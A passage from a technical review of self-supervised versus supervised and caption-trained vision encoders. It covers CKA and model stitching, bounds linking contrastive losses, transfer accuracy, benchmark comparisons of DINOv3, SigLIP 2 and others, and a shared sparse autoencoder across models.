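For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the CKA between SimCLR and supervised layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, and the two networks were less similar than two supervised networks trained from different starting weights. But the stitching penalty was never above 3 percentage points, about the same as for two supervised networks, and it was low whichever network supplied the early layers. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of downloaded self-supervised ResNet-50s, including SimCLR and DINO, to a supervised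 ResNet-50, and the penalty was at most 5 points.

The stitching layer might learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues tested it with an untrained network at the bottom. The penalty was high at the later layers, so the stitching layer could not learn the task alone there. But the penalty was low at the early layers, and a trained network's early layers were also similar to an untrained network's as measured by CKA. A low penalty near the input is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of training have taught the networks the same thing.

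They also varied the labels. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked about as well in a ten-class network as that network's own first half. The same was true when half the training labels were replaced with random ones, but not when all of them were. Early layers seem to depend little on the exact labels, which fits the similarity Grigg and colleagues found there.

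### Why CKA and stitching can both be right

In the earlier bird example, one network represents only the class, and the other also represents the background, at three times the scale. Their CKA was only 0.11, yet the stitching penalty is zero in both directions. If we feed the second network's representation into the first one's readout, the stitching layer multiplies the background by zero, and every answer is right. In the other direction, suppose the second network's readout has weights (1, 0.1), so that the background shifts its score by 0.3. The stitching layer can supply the class and put a zero where the background should be, and every answer is still right.

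CKA compares everything in the two representations, in proportion to its scale. Stitching tests only whether a representation contains the information the task needs in a form the top network can use. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage. If someone appended 1,000 random numbers to a representation, its CKA with the original would fall, but a stitching layer could ignore them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SimCLR and supervised networks differ only superficially, in directions that don't matter for classification.

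The directions that don't matter for the task may be the important ones for an audit. The background is one when the task is to recognise birds, and the patient's sex may be one when the task is to find a disease. In the example, only one network encodes the background and only one readout relies on it, but a stitching penalty of zero reveals neither difference.

Stitching can even succeed when the bottom network lacks the core feature. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained ResNet-18s on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. They trained one network on data where only the digit's shape predicted the label, and another on data where only the colour did. They then stitched the colour network's early layers to the shape network's later ones, using images in which colour and digit always agreed. At all five positions they tried, the stitched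 network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

The colour network might have kept some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They used plain coloured images both to train the bottom network and to do the stitching, and put a network trained on grey digits on top. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although the top network had learned only about digits. Replacing the bottom network with ten clusters of random numbers also worked. With an ImageNet classifier on top, the random clusters gave 100% accuracy at the later stitching positions and less than 5% at the first two.

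Their explanation is that stitching mainly requires well-separated clusters. The stitching layer then only has to map each cluster to a region that the top network assigns to the desired class. It can even match clusters to the wrong classes. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself so that it classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with almost no loss of accuracy at the later layers.

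The tests with plain colours and noise go beyond what Bansal and colleagues did, because the stitching layer learned a different task from the one the top network had been trained on. The test in which colour and digit agree does not have this weakness. The control with an untrained network doesn't answer the objection because, unlike a network that has learned a shortcut, an untrained network doesn't sort images into clean clusters. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to standard stitching not accounting for which changes in the input each network ignores.

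Training the stitching layer on the task causes a further problem. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that such a layer tends to produce representations that happen to give the right answers but are unlike any that the top network receives from its own early layers. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. CKA always picked that layer, but stitching did so only 64% of the time. They recommend fitting the stitching layer to reproduce the top network's own representation, without labels, and using the remaining error as the measure of difference. Between separately trained networks, this method identified the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for CKA and 35.3% for ordinary stitching. None of the measures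 did well on small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and CKA was right only 35% of the time. Most current encoders are transformers, so CKA results for them deserve more caution than those for ResNets.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, fed layer 2 of DINOv2 into the rest of SigLIP 2, an image-text model, and tested the result on a classification of satellite images. Training the stitching layer on the task alone gave an accuracy of 25.1%. When they first trained it to reproduce SigLIP 2's final features, accuracy rose to 51.7%, close to the 53.5% of a linear probe on SigLIP 2. The information had been there all along, and the first method had failed to find a good stitch. At the deeper layers, the stitched model did better than probes on either parent,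 and better than controls in which they inserted the same extra layer into just one of the models. Two models can thus be compatible and still contain different information. (DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 also learned from different data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.)

### A loss without labels that is close to one with labels

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, propose that training without labels produces class structure because the self-supervised loss is already almost a supervised one. They start from a common variant of InfoNCE that leaves the matching view out of the denominator. For a photograph of a heron, the denominator covers every other photograph, including those of other herons. Their second loss, the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss, uses labels only to remove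 the other herons from the denominator. This stops the loss from pushing different herons apart, without adding a term that pulls them together.

For each view, the two losses differ by log(1 + S/D). Here S is the sum of the exponentials for other images of the same class, and D is the sum for images of other classes. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so each exponential lies between 1/e and e. With C classes of n images each, S has fewer than n terms per augmentation and D has (C − 1)n. The ratio S/D is therefore at most ne divided by (C − 1)n/e, which is e²/(C − 1). Averaging over all views gives

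0 ≤ self-supervised loss − negatives-only loss ≤ log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

The upper limit is 0.007 for 1,000 classes, 0.60 for ten, and 2.13 for two. With many classes, two random photographs rarely share a class, so removing the same-class comparisons hardly changes the sum.

To judge these numbers, we need to know how far training can lower the loss. If all views are equally similar, the self-supervised loss is the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If copies of one image have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, it is lower by 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. The formula above has no temperature, which amounts to τ = 1. With a temperature, the same derivation gives e^(2/τ) in place of e², and the limit grows quickly as τ falls:

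| Number of classes | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 20.0 |
| *Possible fall in the loss, for comparison* | *1* | *2* | *10* |

At a temperature of 1 or 0.5, the two losses are nearly the same for 1,000 classes. At 0.1, a common setting, the upper limit on their difference is larger than the most the loss could fall, even with 1,000 classes. The limit describes the worst case, in which all images of a class have the same representation and the representations of all other images point the opposite way, so the actual difference will usually be much smaller. Luthra and colleagues trained SimCLR networks on random selections of classes and found that the difference shrank as the number of classes grew.

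Audits often concern properties with two values, such as a patient's sex or whether an X-ray carries a hospital's marker. For these, the bound gives almost no information at any temperature, and even less when one value is more common than the other. With a 90–10 split, the limit at τ = 1 is 4.2. An auditor therefore can't use this theorem to argue that an encoder trained without labels will treat such a property as a supervised encoder would, or that it fails to encode the property.

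### Random classes satisfy the same bound

The closeness of the two losses can't by itself explain why herons cluster. The proof of the bound uses only the sizes of the classes, and Luthra and colleagues point out that it holds for every labelling with classes of that size. If we divided the ImageNet photographs at random into 1,000 equal groups, the self-supervised loss would still be within 0.007 of the loss that uses those groups as labels, but we wouldn't expect an encoder to cluster the photographs in each group.

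Luthra and colleagues prove that when the negatives-only loss is at its minimum, with C balanced classes and at least C − 1 dimensions, all augmented copies of an image have the same representation, and so do all images of a class. The loss never pulls two heron photographs together, but it pushes both away from the same photographs of other classes, so the best position for one is also the best for the other. The class centres are equally long, add up to zero, and have a cosine similarity of −1/(C − 1) with one another. Two centres lie opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the centres are almost at right angles to one another.

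Cross-entropy and several other supervised losses have minimisers with the same geometry. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described the pattern, known as neural collapse, in classifiers near the end of training. It combines class collapse with this regular arrangement of the class centres, and the final classifier's weights line up with those centres.

The proof treats every representation as a point that can move freely, so it doesn't depend on what the photographs show. If the labels are random groups, the supervised loss is lowest when each random group collapses to a single point. A single encoder can't collapse both the herons and the random groups, yet its self-supervised loss is close to both supervised losses. Two losses can therefore have nearly equal values everywhere and very different minimisers.

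The collapse lowers the loss very little. Suppose an encoder has enough dimensions to place every photograph at right angles to every other, with no class structure. At a temperature of 1, its negatives-only loss is 1/(C − 1) above the minimum, or about 0.001 for 1,000 classes. An encoder could therefore come that close to the best supervised value without placing photographs of the same class any closer together than photographs of different classes.

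The missing part of the explanation probably lies in the networks and the augmentations. A real encoder can't move each photograph's representation independently. Two pictures of herons share shapes and textures, and a network that responds to these will move both representations in similar directions. Luthra and colleagues mention an earlier proof along these lines. It limits the encoder's capacity so that splitting a natural cluster of images would also separate some image from its own augmented copies, which would raise the loss. On this account, the classes that emerge are groups of images that the network responds to similarly, and they may not be the groups a person would choose. If all the herons in a dataset stand in water, the water may contribute to the cluster as much as the birds do.

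In experiments, the two losses produced networks with clear differences. Luthra and colleagues trained wide ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 with each loss and fitted linear probes with 100 labelled examples per class. The probes reached 61.7% after self-supervised training and 73.7% after training with the negatives-only loss. The self-supervised network had nonetheless come fairly close to the other in the value of the negatives-only loss itself. (They also derive a bound on a probe's error when labelled examples are few, which belongs with the results on transfer.)

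### Whether the representations stay together during training

Close losses don't guarantee similar representations, so Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) compared the representations directly in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained ResNet-50s with either the self-supervised loss or the negatives-only loss, using the same starting weights, batches and augmentations for both. This removes the main weakness of the comparison by Grigg and colleagues, but it also replaces ordinary supervised training with a method much more similar to SimCLR.

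After 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100, the weights of the two networks had moved from their common starting point in directions 85.7° apart. In about ten million dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so these weight changes were nearly unrelated. But the two networks' representations of one class had moved in directions only 27.8° apart.

The second angle is less informative than the first. Luthra and colleagues took 100 images of a single class, reduced all the representations to three dimensions, and averaged them into one point per network, so the angle describes only how the average of that class moved. The average could move the same way in two networks that arrange the individual images within the class differently, and a property such as the background would appear in that arrangement.

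CKA, which takes the individual images into account, gives stronger evidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the CKA between the self-supervised and the negatives-only network was 0.87 after 1,000 epochs. It was 0.043 between the self-supervised network and one trained with the usual supervised contrastive loss, which pulls all images of a class together. Networks trained with cross-entropy were in between, with a modest similarity to the self-supervised network that fell at first and then rose. So the self-supervised representations are close to those from the negatives-only supervised loss, which hardly anyone uses in practice, but quite different from those produced by the commonly used supervised losses.

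The two networks can have a CKA of 0.043 and still both encode the classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, linear probes reached 44.6% accuracy for the self-supervised network, 45.8% for the negatives-only loss, 48.7% for the usual supervised contrastive loss, and 52.6% for cross-entropy. Differences within the classes can greatly lower CKA on their own. If one network put every image at right angles to all the others and another put each class at a single point, their CKA would be about one divided by the square root of the number of images per class, which is 0.14 for 50 images per class and 0.045 for 500. Real self-supervised networks are less extreme, but the example shows that CKA can be close to zero when one network keeps the differences between individual images and another discards them.

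Luthra and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the CKA during training, under a simplified procedure that updates the similarities between images directly instead of the weights. The bound improves with more classes and a higher temperature, but they acknowledge that it can become useless after the first few epochs of large-scale training. It is probably weaker than they suggest, because they put the term for the difference between the two losses at about 0.01 for 1,000 classes and batches of 512, while their formula gives at least 1.7 at a temperature of 1. Chance variation in the number of images per class in a batch contributes far more to this term than the number of classes does.

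The experiments showed the predicted trends. With random subsets of the classes as training data, the two networks were more alike the more classes there were, and networks trained at a temperature of 1 were more alike than those trained at 0.5 or 0.1. For any number of classes, the similarity tended to decline as training went on. The calculation above suggests why. Under the negatives-only loss, the reward for collapsing the classes is about 1/(C − 1), which is large for two classes and tiny for 1,000. With two classes, the loss therefore pushes the supervised network away from the self-supervised one strongly from the start. With many classes the push is weak, and the networks may diverge only after long training.

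## Transfer from ImageNet labels and from unlabelled images

The transfer accuracy of a frozen encoder is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on its features for a new dataset. Class collapse should lower transfer accuracy, because the new task may depend on differences that the old labels ignored. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this effect within supervised learning. For each of nine losses, they trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet and tested the frozen networks on eight other datasets, including foods, flowers, bird species and car models.

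### Sharper classes and worse transfer

The baseline was ordinary cross-entropy, for which the network's final layer computes one score per class, called a logit, and the logits are converted to probabilities. Four of the other losses add regularisation to cross-entropy. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability slightly below 1, dropout sets random entries of the representation to zero during training, and the other two penalise large final-layer weights or large logits. Logit normalisation fixes the norm of the logit vector. Cosine softmax computes each logit as the cosine similarity between the representation and that class's weights, divided by a temperature. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, and squared error penalises the squared distance of the logits from fixed targets.

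To compare the resulting representations, Kornblith and colleagues defined class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance between images of the same class) / (average distance between all images)

where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. If the average distance between all images is 0.60 and the average within classes is 0.39, R² is 0.35. Complete collapse gives an R² of 1. With equally large classes, R² is the CKA between the representation and the labels, computed from cosine similarities, so it is close to the measure Grigg and colleagues used to follow class information through the layers.

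| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Car models, frozen | Bird species, frozen | Average of eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0% | 60.3% | 55.4% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 54.8% | 53.6% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 86.3% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5% | 54.7% | 53.6% | 86.4% |
| Logit normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8% | 45.4% | 50.7% | 85.2% |
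| Final-layer penalty | 0.572 | 77.7% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 86.4% |
| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7% | 48.3% | 48.1% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 15.3% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

Every alternative loss separated the ImageNet classes more sharply than cross-entropy did, and all except squared error gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy. But the networks trained with these alternatives transferred worse when frozen. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

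These losses differ in many ways, so a second experiment that varied only the temperature of cosine softmax is better evidence. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.236 to 0.770 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, but reduced accuracy at identifying car models from 62.9% to 25.7%. Between 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed while car accuracy fell by 19 points, so ImageNet accuracy alone would give no reason to choose the lower temperature.

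The exception to the trend was a set of cat and dog breeds, where slightly sharper separation helped. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and mapping an ImageNet classifier's predictions directly to breeds gives 71.2% accuracy. Sharper separation also helped when Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final layer and relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images. They describe such representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

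Fine-tuning the whole network, so that all its weights can change, instead of freezing it almost removes the differences between losses (last column of the table). The network trained with squared error goes from 15.3% to 91.4% on car models, about the same as cross-entropy at 91.3%. Measured by CKA, the nine losses produced similar representations except in about the last third of the network, which is also the part that fine-tuning changes most. The earlier layers may therefore have kept the information needed to tell cars apart, although the network could also have learned some of it during fine-tuning.

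All the networks in this study learned from labels, so its trend does not necessarily hold for self-supervised ones. An untrained network also has little class separation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the purely self-supervised network transferred worse on average than the purely supervised one.

### Which kind of spread causes errors

A representation can have a lot of spread within each class and still support an accurate classifier. Luthra and colleagues proved a bound that explains why. For two classes, take the variance of the representations around their class centre and divide it by the squared distance between the two centres. Call this the total spread, V. The directional spread, Ṽ, is the same ratio but counts only variation along the line between the centres. With C classes and m labelled examples of each, where m is at least 10,

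error ≤ (C − 1) · (14·Ṽ + 28.5·V/m)

with Ṽ and V averaged over all pairs of classes. The bound holds for a linear classifier that makes as few errors as possible on the labelled examples, and for one that assigns each image to the nearest class centre.

The second classifier shows where the two terms come from. Moving an image's representation at right angles to the line between two centres changes its squared distance to both by the same amount, so the classifier's answer stays the same. If the centres are known exactly, the classifier makes an error only when the representation is displaced from its own class's centre, along that line, by at least half the distance between the centres. The probability of this is at most 4Ṽ by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average. In practice, the classifier estimates the centres from the labelled examples.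 Variation in every direction affects these estimates, but averaging over m examples divides its variance by m.

Suppose two classes have a directional spread of 0.005 and a total spread of 0.5, as they would if the variation were equal in 100 directions. With 50 labelled examples per class, the bound on the error is 14 × 0.005 + 28.5 × 0.5/50 = 0.07 + 0.285, or 0.355. With 500 examples, the second term falls to 0.0285 and the bound to 0.099. If the representation had collapsed in every direction except the one between the class centres, the total spread would also be 0.005, and the bound with 50 examples would be 0.073. So for classes included in the training labels, collapse mainly reduces the number of labelled examples needed.

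The bound is loose because its constants are large. Below 34 examples per class, the bound in this example exceeds 0.5, which is the error of guessing. With ten classes and the same spreads, the bound is nine times larger, and even with 500 examples per class it is 0.89, barely below the 0.9 error of guessing. Luthra and colleagues also derive a version with better constants, which came fairly close to the measured errors in their experiments. An earlier bound depended on the total spread regardless of the number of labelled examples, so it could not explain why self-supervised encoders do well even when their classes are not tightly clustered.

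For a new task, the relevant centres are those of the new classes. Two models of sports car may share an ImageNet label, in which case collapse moves their centres closer together. This would do no harm if all the variation within the class shrank by the same factor, because both ratios would stay the same. But if the distance between the two models halves and the other variation doesn't shrink, both spreads quadruple. In the example with 500 labelled images, the bound rises from 0.099 to 0.394. This may explain why sharper ImageNet classes went with worse transfer. Kornblith and colleagues did not test this explanation, because they measured the spread within ImageNet classes and not within the new ones.

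### Current frozen encoders

By August 2025, the best self-supervised encoder, DINOv3, was about as accurate as the best caption-trained encoders at classification and much better at tasks that need an answer for each part of the image. Siméoni and colleagues compared it with two caption-trained encoders, Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2, and with three other self-supervised ones: DINOv2; Franca, which learned from public datasets; and Web-DINO, a 7-billion-parameter model from Fan, Tong and colleagues' *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025). They froze each encoder and trained a linear layer on top.

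| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Species (iNaturalist 2021) | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Depth error (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained with captions* | | | | | | |
| Perception Encoder | 1.9 billion | 89.3% | 80.2% | 87.0% | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.2 billion | 89.1% | 78.6% | 82.7% | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| *Self-supervised* | | | | | | |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 87.3% | 66.4% | 86.1% | 49.5 | 0.372 |
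| Franca | 1.1 billion | 84.8% | 54.5% | 70.6% | 46.3 | 0.445 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 85.9% | 69.7% | 74.1% | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 88.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% | 55.9 | 0.309 |

ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult pictures of everyday objects, and the classifiers in that column were trained only on ImageNet. Segmentation assigns each part of a scene to a category. Its score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover, averaged over categories. Depth error is the root mean squared error in metres, so lower is better.

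Siméoni and colleagues also cite a supervised transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on billions of labelled images. Under a slightly different protocol, it reached 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet. This is the best ImageNet result in the comparison, but DINOv3 and both caption-trained models do better on ObjectNet, which has more difficult pictures.

DINOv3 leads the caption-trained models by at least 13 points in segmentation, a much larger gap than any difference in ImageNet accuracy. Its masked objective rewards it for representing individual patches, while captions usually describe a whole picture and seldom show where one object ends and the next begins. DINOv3 also does well at recognising particular things. In ranking photographs from a difficult set of Oxford landmarks by similarity to a query, it reached a mean average precision of 60.7, compared with 32.7 for Perception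 Encoder.

Two encoders from 2026 improve on some of these results. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-Vision, a self-supervised model with 1.1 billion parameters that also learns to predict where object boundaries run through hidden patches. Its depth error on NYUv2 is 0.296, lower than that of the much larger DINOv3. It scores below DINOv3 on ADE20K, where it reaches 53.5, and on ImageNet, where it reaches 86.3% compared with 87.9% for DINOv3 in the paper's own test.

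*Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VANE, a model that learns from video by predicting how a frozen DINOv2 would represent the next frame. The paper compares VANE with the 0.8-billion-parameter version of DINOv3. VANE was better at estimating depth on NYUv2 (an error of 0.329 against 0.352) but worse at segmentation (a score of 51.0 against 54.8). On a collection of short clips in which the motion determines the label, VANE was correct 75.9% of the time and DINOv3 63.1%. But VANE's training data included that collection, whereas DINOv3 learned only from still images.

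### Objective, data, size and distillation

We can't tell from the table of encoders how much of DINOv3's lead comes from training without labels. Web-DINO is also self-supervised and about the same size as DINOv3, but its segmentation score is 13 points lower and no better than SigLIP 2's. Experiments that hold some of the other factors fixed are more informative.

Fan and colleagues trained CLIP with captions and Web-DINO, a DINOv2-style encoder, without them on the same two billion web images, at sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They connected each frozen encoder to the same language model and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. CLIP mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, but Web-DINO continued to improve and had the higher average score from 5 billion on. When they trained Web-DINO on ImageNet alone, making it larger didn't help. Increasing model size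 therefore seems to improve self-supervised encoders only if the training data are varied enough.

The captions gave CLIP an advantage mainly in reading text and charts. To test whether this advantage required captions, Fan and colleagues selected images containing text and trained 2-billion-parameter encoders on them without captions. Each encoder still saw two billion examples, so the smaller collections were repeated many times.

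| Encoder | Share of the images used | All questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 100% | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | 100% | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, images with text | 50.3% | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 1.3% | 53.7 | 40.4 |

Changing the selection of training images raised the score on text and charts by 13.6 points, more than the original gap to CLIP. This shows that an encoder can learn to represent text without captions. Whether captions would still help is untested, because no CLIP model was trained on the selected images. The selection itself also depended on human language, because the filter was a model trained on images and text.

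The choice of data also matters in DINOv3. When Siméoni and colleagues replaced raw web images with their selected mixture in a shortened training run, accuracy on iNaturalist species rose from 70.1% to 87.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.8% to 87.2%. Part of the mixture consists of images retrieved for their similarity to established datasets, so it favours the kinds of pictures used in the tests. LingBot-Vision similarly used NYUv2 and ADE20K pictures as queries to gather its training images. Both practices make the test tasks less new to the model, although neither puts test labels into training.

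The objective can have a large effect on some tasks and almost none on others. During DINOv3's long training, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation began to deteriorate after about 200,000 steps. The patches of an image were becoming too similar to the representation of the whole. The remedy, called Gram anchoring, compares two tables of similarities between all patches of an image, one from the current network and one from an earlier version with better patch features. The added loss is

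‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where X_S and X_G hold the current and earlier patch representations, one row per patch, each scaled to length one. It penalises changes in the similarities between patches but lets the representations themselves move. With the best settings, segmentation on ADE20K improved from 50.3 to 55.7 and depth error fell from 0.307 to 0.281, while ImageNet accuracy slipped from 88.2% to 88.0%. Anyone comparing only ImageNet scores would have missed the improvement.

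A small test by Fu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet images without labels, with and without the boundary target, and kept the other settings fixed. Adding the target lowered depth error from 0.474 to 0.446 but raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points. Hiding the boundary patches without training the model to predict their geometry brought no gain, so the improvement came from the target itself.

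Distillation, in which a small student network learns to match a large teacher's outputs, makes it harder to judge how much size matters. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a DINOv3 student with 0.3 billion parameters scored 55.0 on ADE20K, almost as much as its 6.7-billion-parameter teacher and far more than the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO. A small encoder can evidently hold good features, but the student's result still depends on the data and computing power used to train the teacher.

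VANE depends on an earlier encoder too. Yao and colleagues replaced its DINOv2 targets with SigLIP 2's in a shorter training run, and its segmentation score fell from 45.1 to 29.6. When they kept the DINOv2 targets but had the model predict one patch at a time instead of a whole frame, the score fell to 22.4. Calling VANE "self-supervised" doesn't specify the teacher or the prediction task, though both affected segmentation.

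### Where labels and captions still help

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest comparison of captions with self-supervision, though it is small. It trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs. Linear probes were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. CLIP did better on car models, with 74.7% to DINO's 54.1%, and on bird species, with 52.3% to 43.0%. Web captions often name a car's make, which DINO's loss does not directly reward the model for learning. CLIP's advantage does not cover every fine distinction, since DINO was two points better on flowers. Both models trained briefly by current standards, and DINO may need longer.

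At larger scale, caption-trained encoders have a narrower advantage. The caption-trained Perception Encoder averages 94.5% over twelve smaller classification datasets, against 93.0% for DINOv3, and is slightly ahead on scenes. On species, it leads by one point on iNaturalist 2018 but trails by almost three on iNaturalist 2021. Caption-trained encoders can also classify a picture from the names of the classes, without any labelled examples. DINOv3 could do this only after Siméoni and colleagues used captions to train a text encoder to match it.

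Off-the-shelf self-supervised encoders are still weak at reading text in images. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs many encoders with the same small language model. On questions about text in images, the language model scored 21.1 with MetaCLIP 2, a caption-trained encoder, and 11.9 with a larger encoder, the self-supervised DINOv3. The averages over all the tests were nearly equal (36.9 and 36.6) because DINOv3 did better on other tasks, such as describing photographs.

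Even weak labels can also help in a specialised field. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) adapts encoders to new kinds of images using the images' metadata. On wildlife-camera photographs unlike those in the training set, the frozen SigLIP 2 encoder had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 11.3. Further self-supervised training on the new kind of image raised the score to 16.9, and adding the metadata raised it to 21.4. On satellite images, the same two steps raised worst-group accuracy from 30.0% to 35.1% and then to 36.8%. The metadata therefore contributed almost half of the gain on the wildlife photographs, but only about a quarter on the satellite images.

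### What a transfer score leaves open

Liu and colleagues trained two encoders, CLIP and DINO, that differ by 0.6 points on ImageNet but arrange images differently in ways those scores don't show. They searched the training data for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or some written text, while pairs that were close only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. Choosing extreme pairs exaggerates the difference, and similarity values from two models are not on a common scale.

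Even this comparison shows only what the encoders represent. The linear classifier can use any feature that correlates with the new labels, so DINOv3's 89.8% on iNaturalist could come from features of the animals and plants, their habitats, or both.

Two classifiers can have the same transfer accuracy but use different features. Suppose a test set has 1,000 bird photographs, 950 with the usual background for the species and 50 with an unusual one. One classifier uses only the bird and is right 95% of the time on either background. Another uses only the background, so it is right on all 950 usual photographs and wrong on the other 50. Both have a transfer accuracy of 95%, but testing them on only the unusual photographs would show the difference.

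## Concepts found in DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer

One way to distinguish two equally accurate networks is to compare their mistakes on unusual images. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2020) did this with eight self-supervised networks and 24 supervised ones. The self-supervised networks were all ResNet-50s trained by contrastive methods, including three versions of SimCLR, and each had a linear classifier fitted to the ImageNet labels. The tests used 15 datasets on which people had already completed more than 130,000 trials.

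### Errors and textures in early self-supervised networks

On the twelve datasets of distorted images, most of the self-supervised networks did no better than the supervised ones. SimCLR was the exception and was much more accurate on images with uniform noise, low contrast or only their fine detail left. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether this came from SimCLR's loss or from its augmentations. Under heavy noise, each of the networks they examined more closely put nearly every image in a single category, while people spread their mistakes over many. The category was "knife" for a supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for three self-supervised networks, including a SimCLR one.

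To find out whether two networks fail on the same images, Geirhos and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two networks or people agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If two networks are each right on 80% of images, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance. κ measures agreement beyond chance, so if they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ averaged 0.32 between pairs of people. Self-supervised and supervised networks agreed with each other about as much as networks of the same kind did, and much more than either agreed with people.

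The last test used images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Most self-supervised networks were strongly biased toward texture, as supervised ones usually are. The SimCLR networks classified by texture in 58% to 61% of their decisions, about as often as the supervised Inception-V3. So texture bias does not require training the encoder on labels. But every readout in the study was trained on ImageNet labels, and the tests measured encoder and readout together. An encoder that represents shape well could still appear texture-biased if its readout gave texture more weight.

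Newer encoders do better on pictures with little natural texture. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, fitted linear classifiers to ImageNet photographs and tested them on pencil sketches of the same classes. Accuracy on the sketches was 62.2% for DINOv2, 53.5% for CLIP and 28.8% for a ResNet trained only on ImageNet, although all three scored between 79% and 84% on photographs. This is weaker evidence than the cat with elephant skin, because a sketch removes the texture without adding a misleading one. DINOv2 and CLIP also learned from far more varied pictures, which may have included drawings.

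### One set of units for three models

Shared mistakes and a high CKA don't reveal which features two networks share. A sparse autoencoder gives a list of candidate features, but researchers who train a separate one for each model must then match the lists. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoided this step in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* by training a single set of 6,144 units jointly on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

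Each model represents every patch of an image as a list of at most 768 numbers. In each training step, the program picks one of the models at random, say DINOv2. An input layer specific to DINOv2 turns its representation of a patch into activations of the 6,144 units, and the program sets all but the few largest to zero. Three output layers, one per model, then reconstruct all three models' representations of that patch from the same activations. The loss is the sum of the three errors:

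loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZDⱼ‖, with Z = TopK(Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ))

Aᵢ holds the representations from the chosen model i, Wᵢ and bᵢ belong to its input layer, Z holds the unit activations, and Dⱼ is the output layer for model j. The program then adjusts the chosen model's input and output layers and picks a model again. If a unit fired for dog faces on input from DINOv2 but for wheels on input from SigLIP, the output layers would reconstruct the wrong thing in one of the two cases, so training tends to give each unit the same meaning for all three models.

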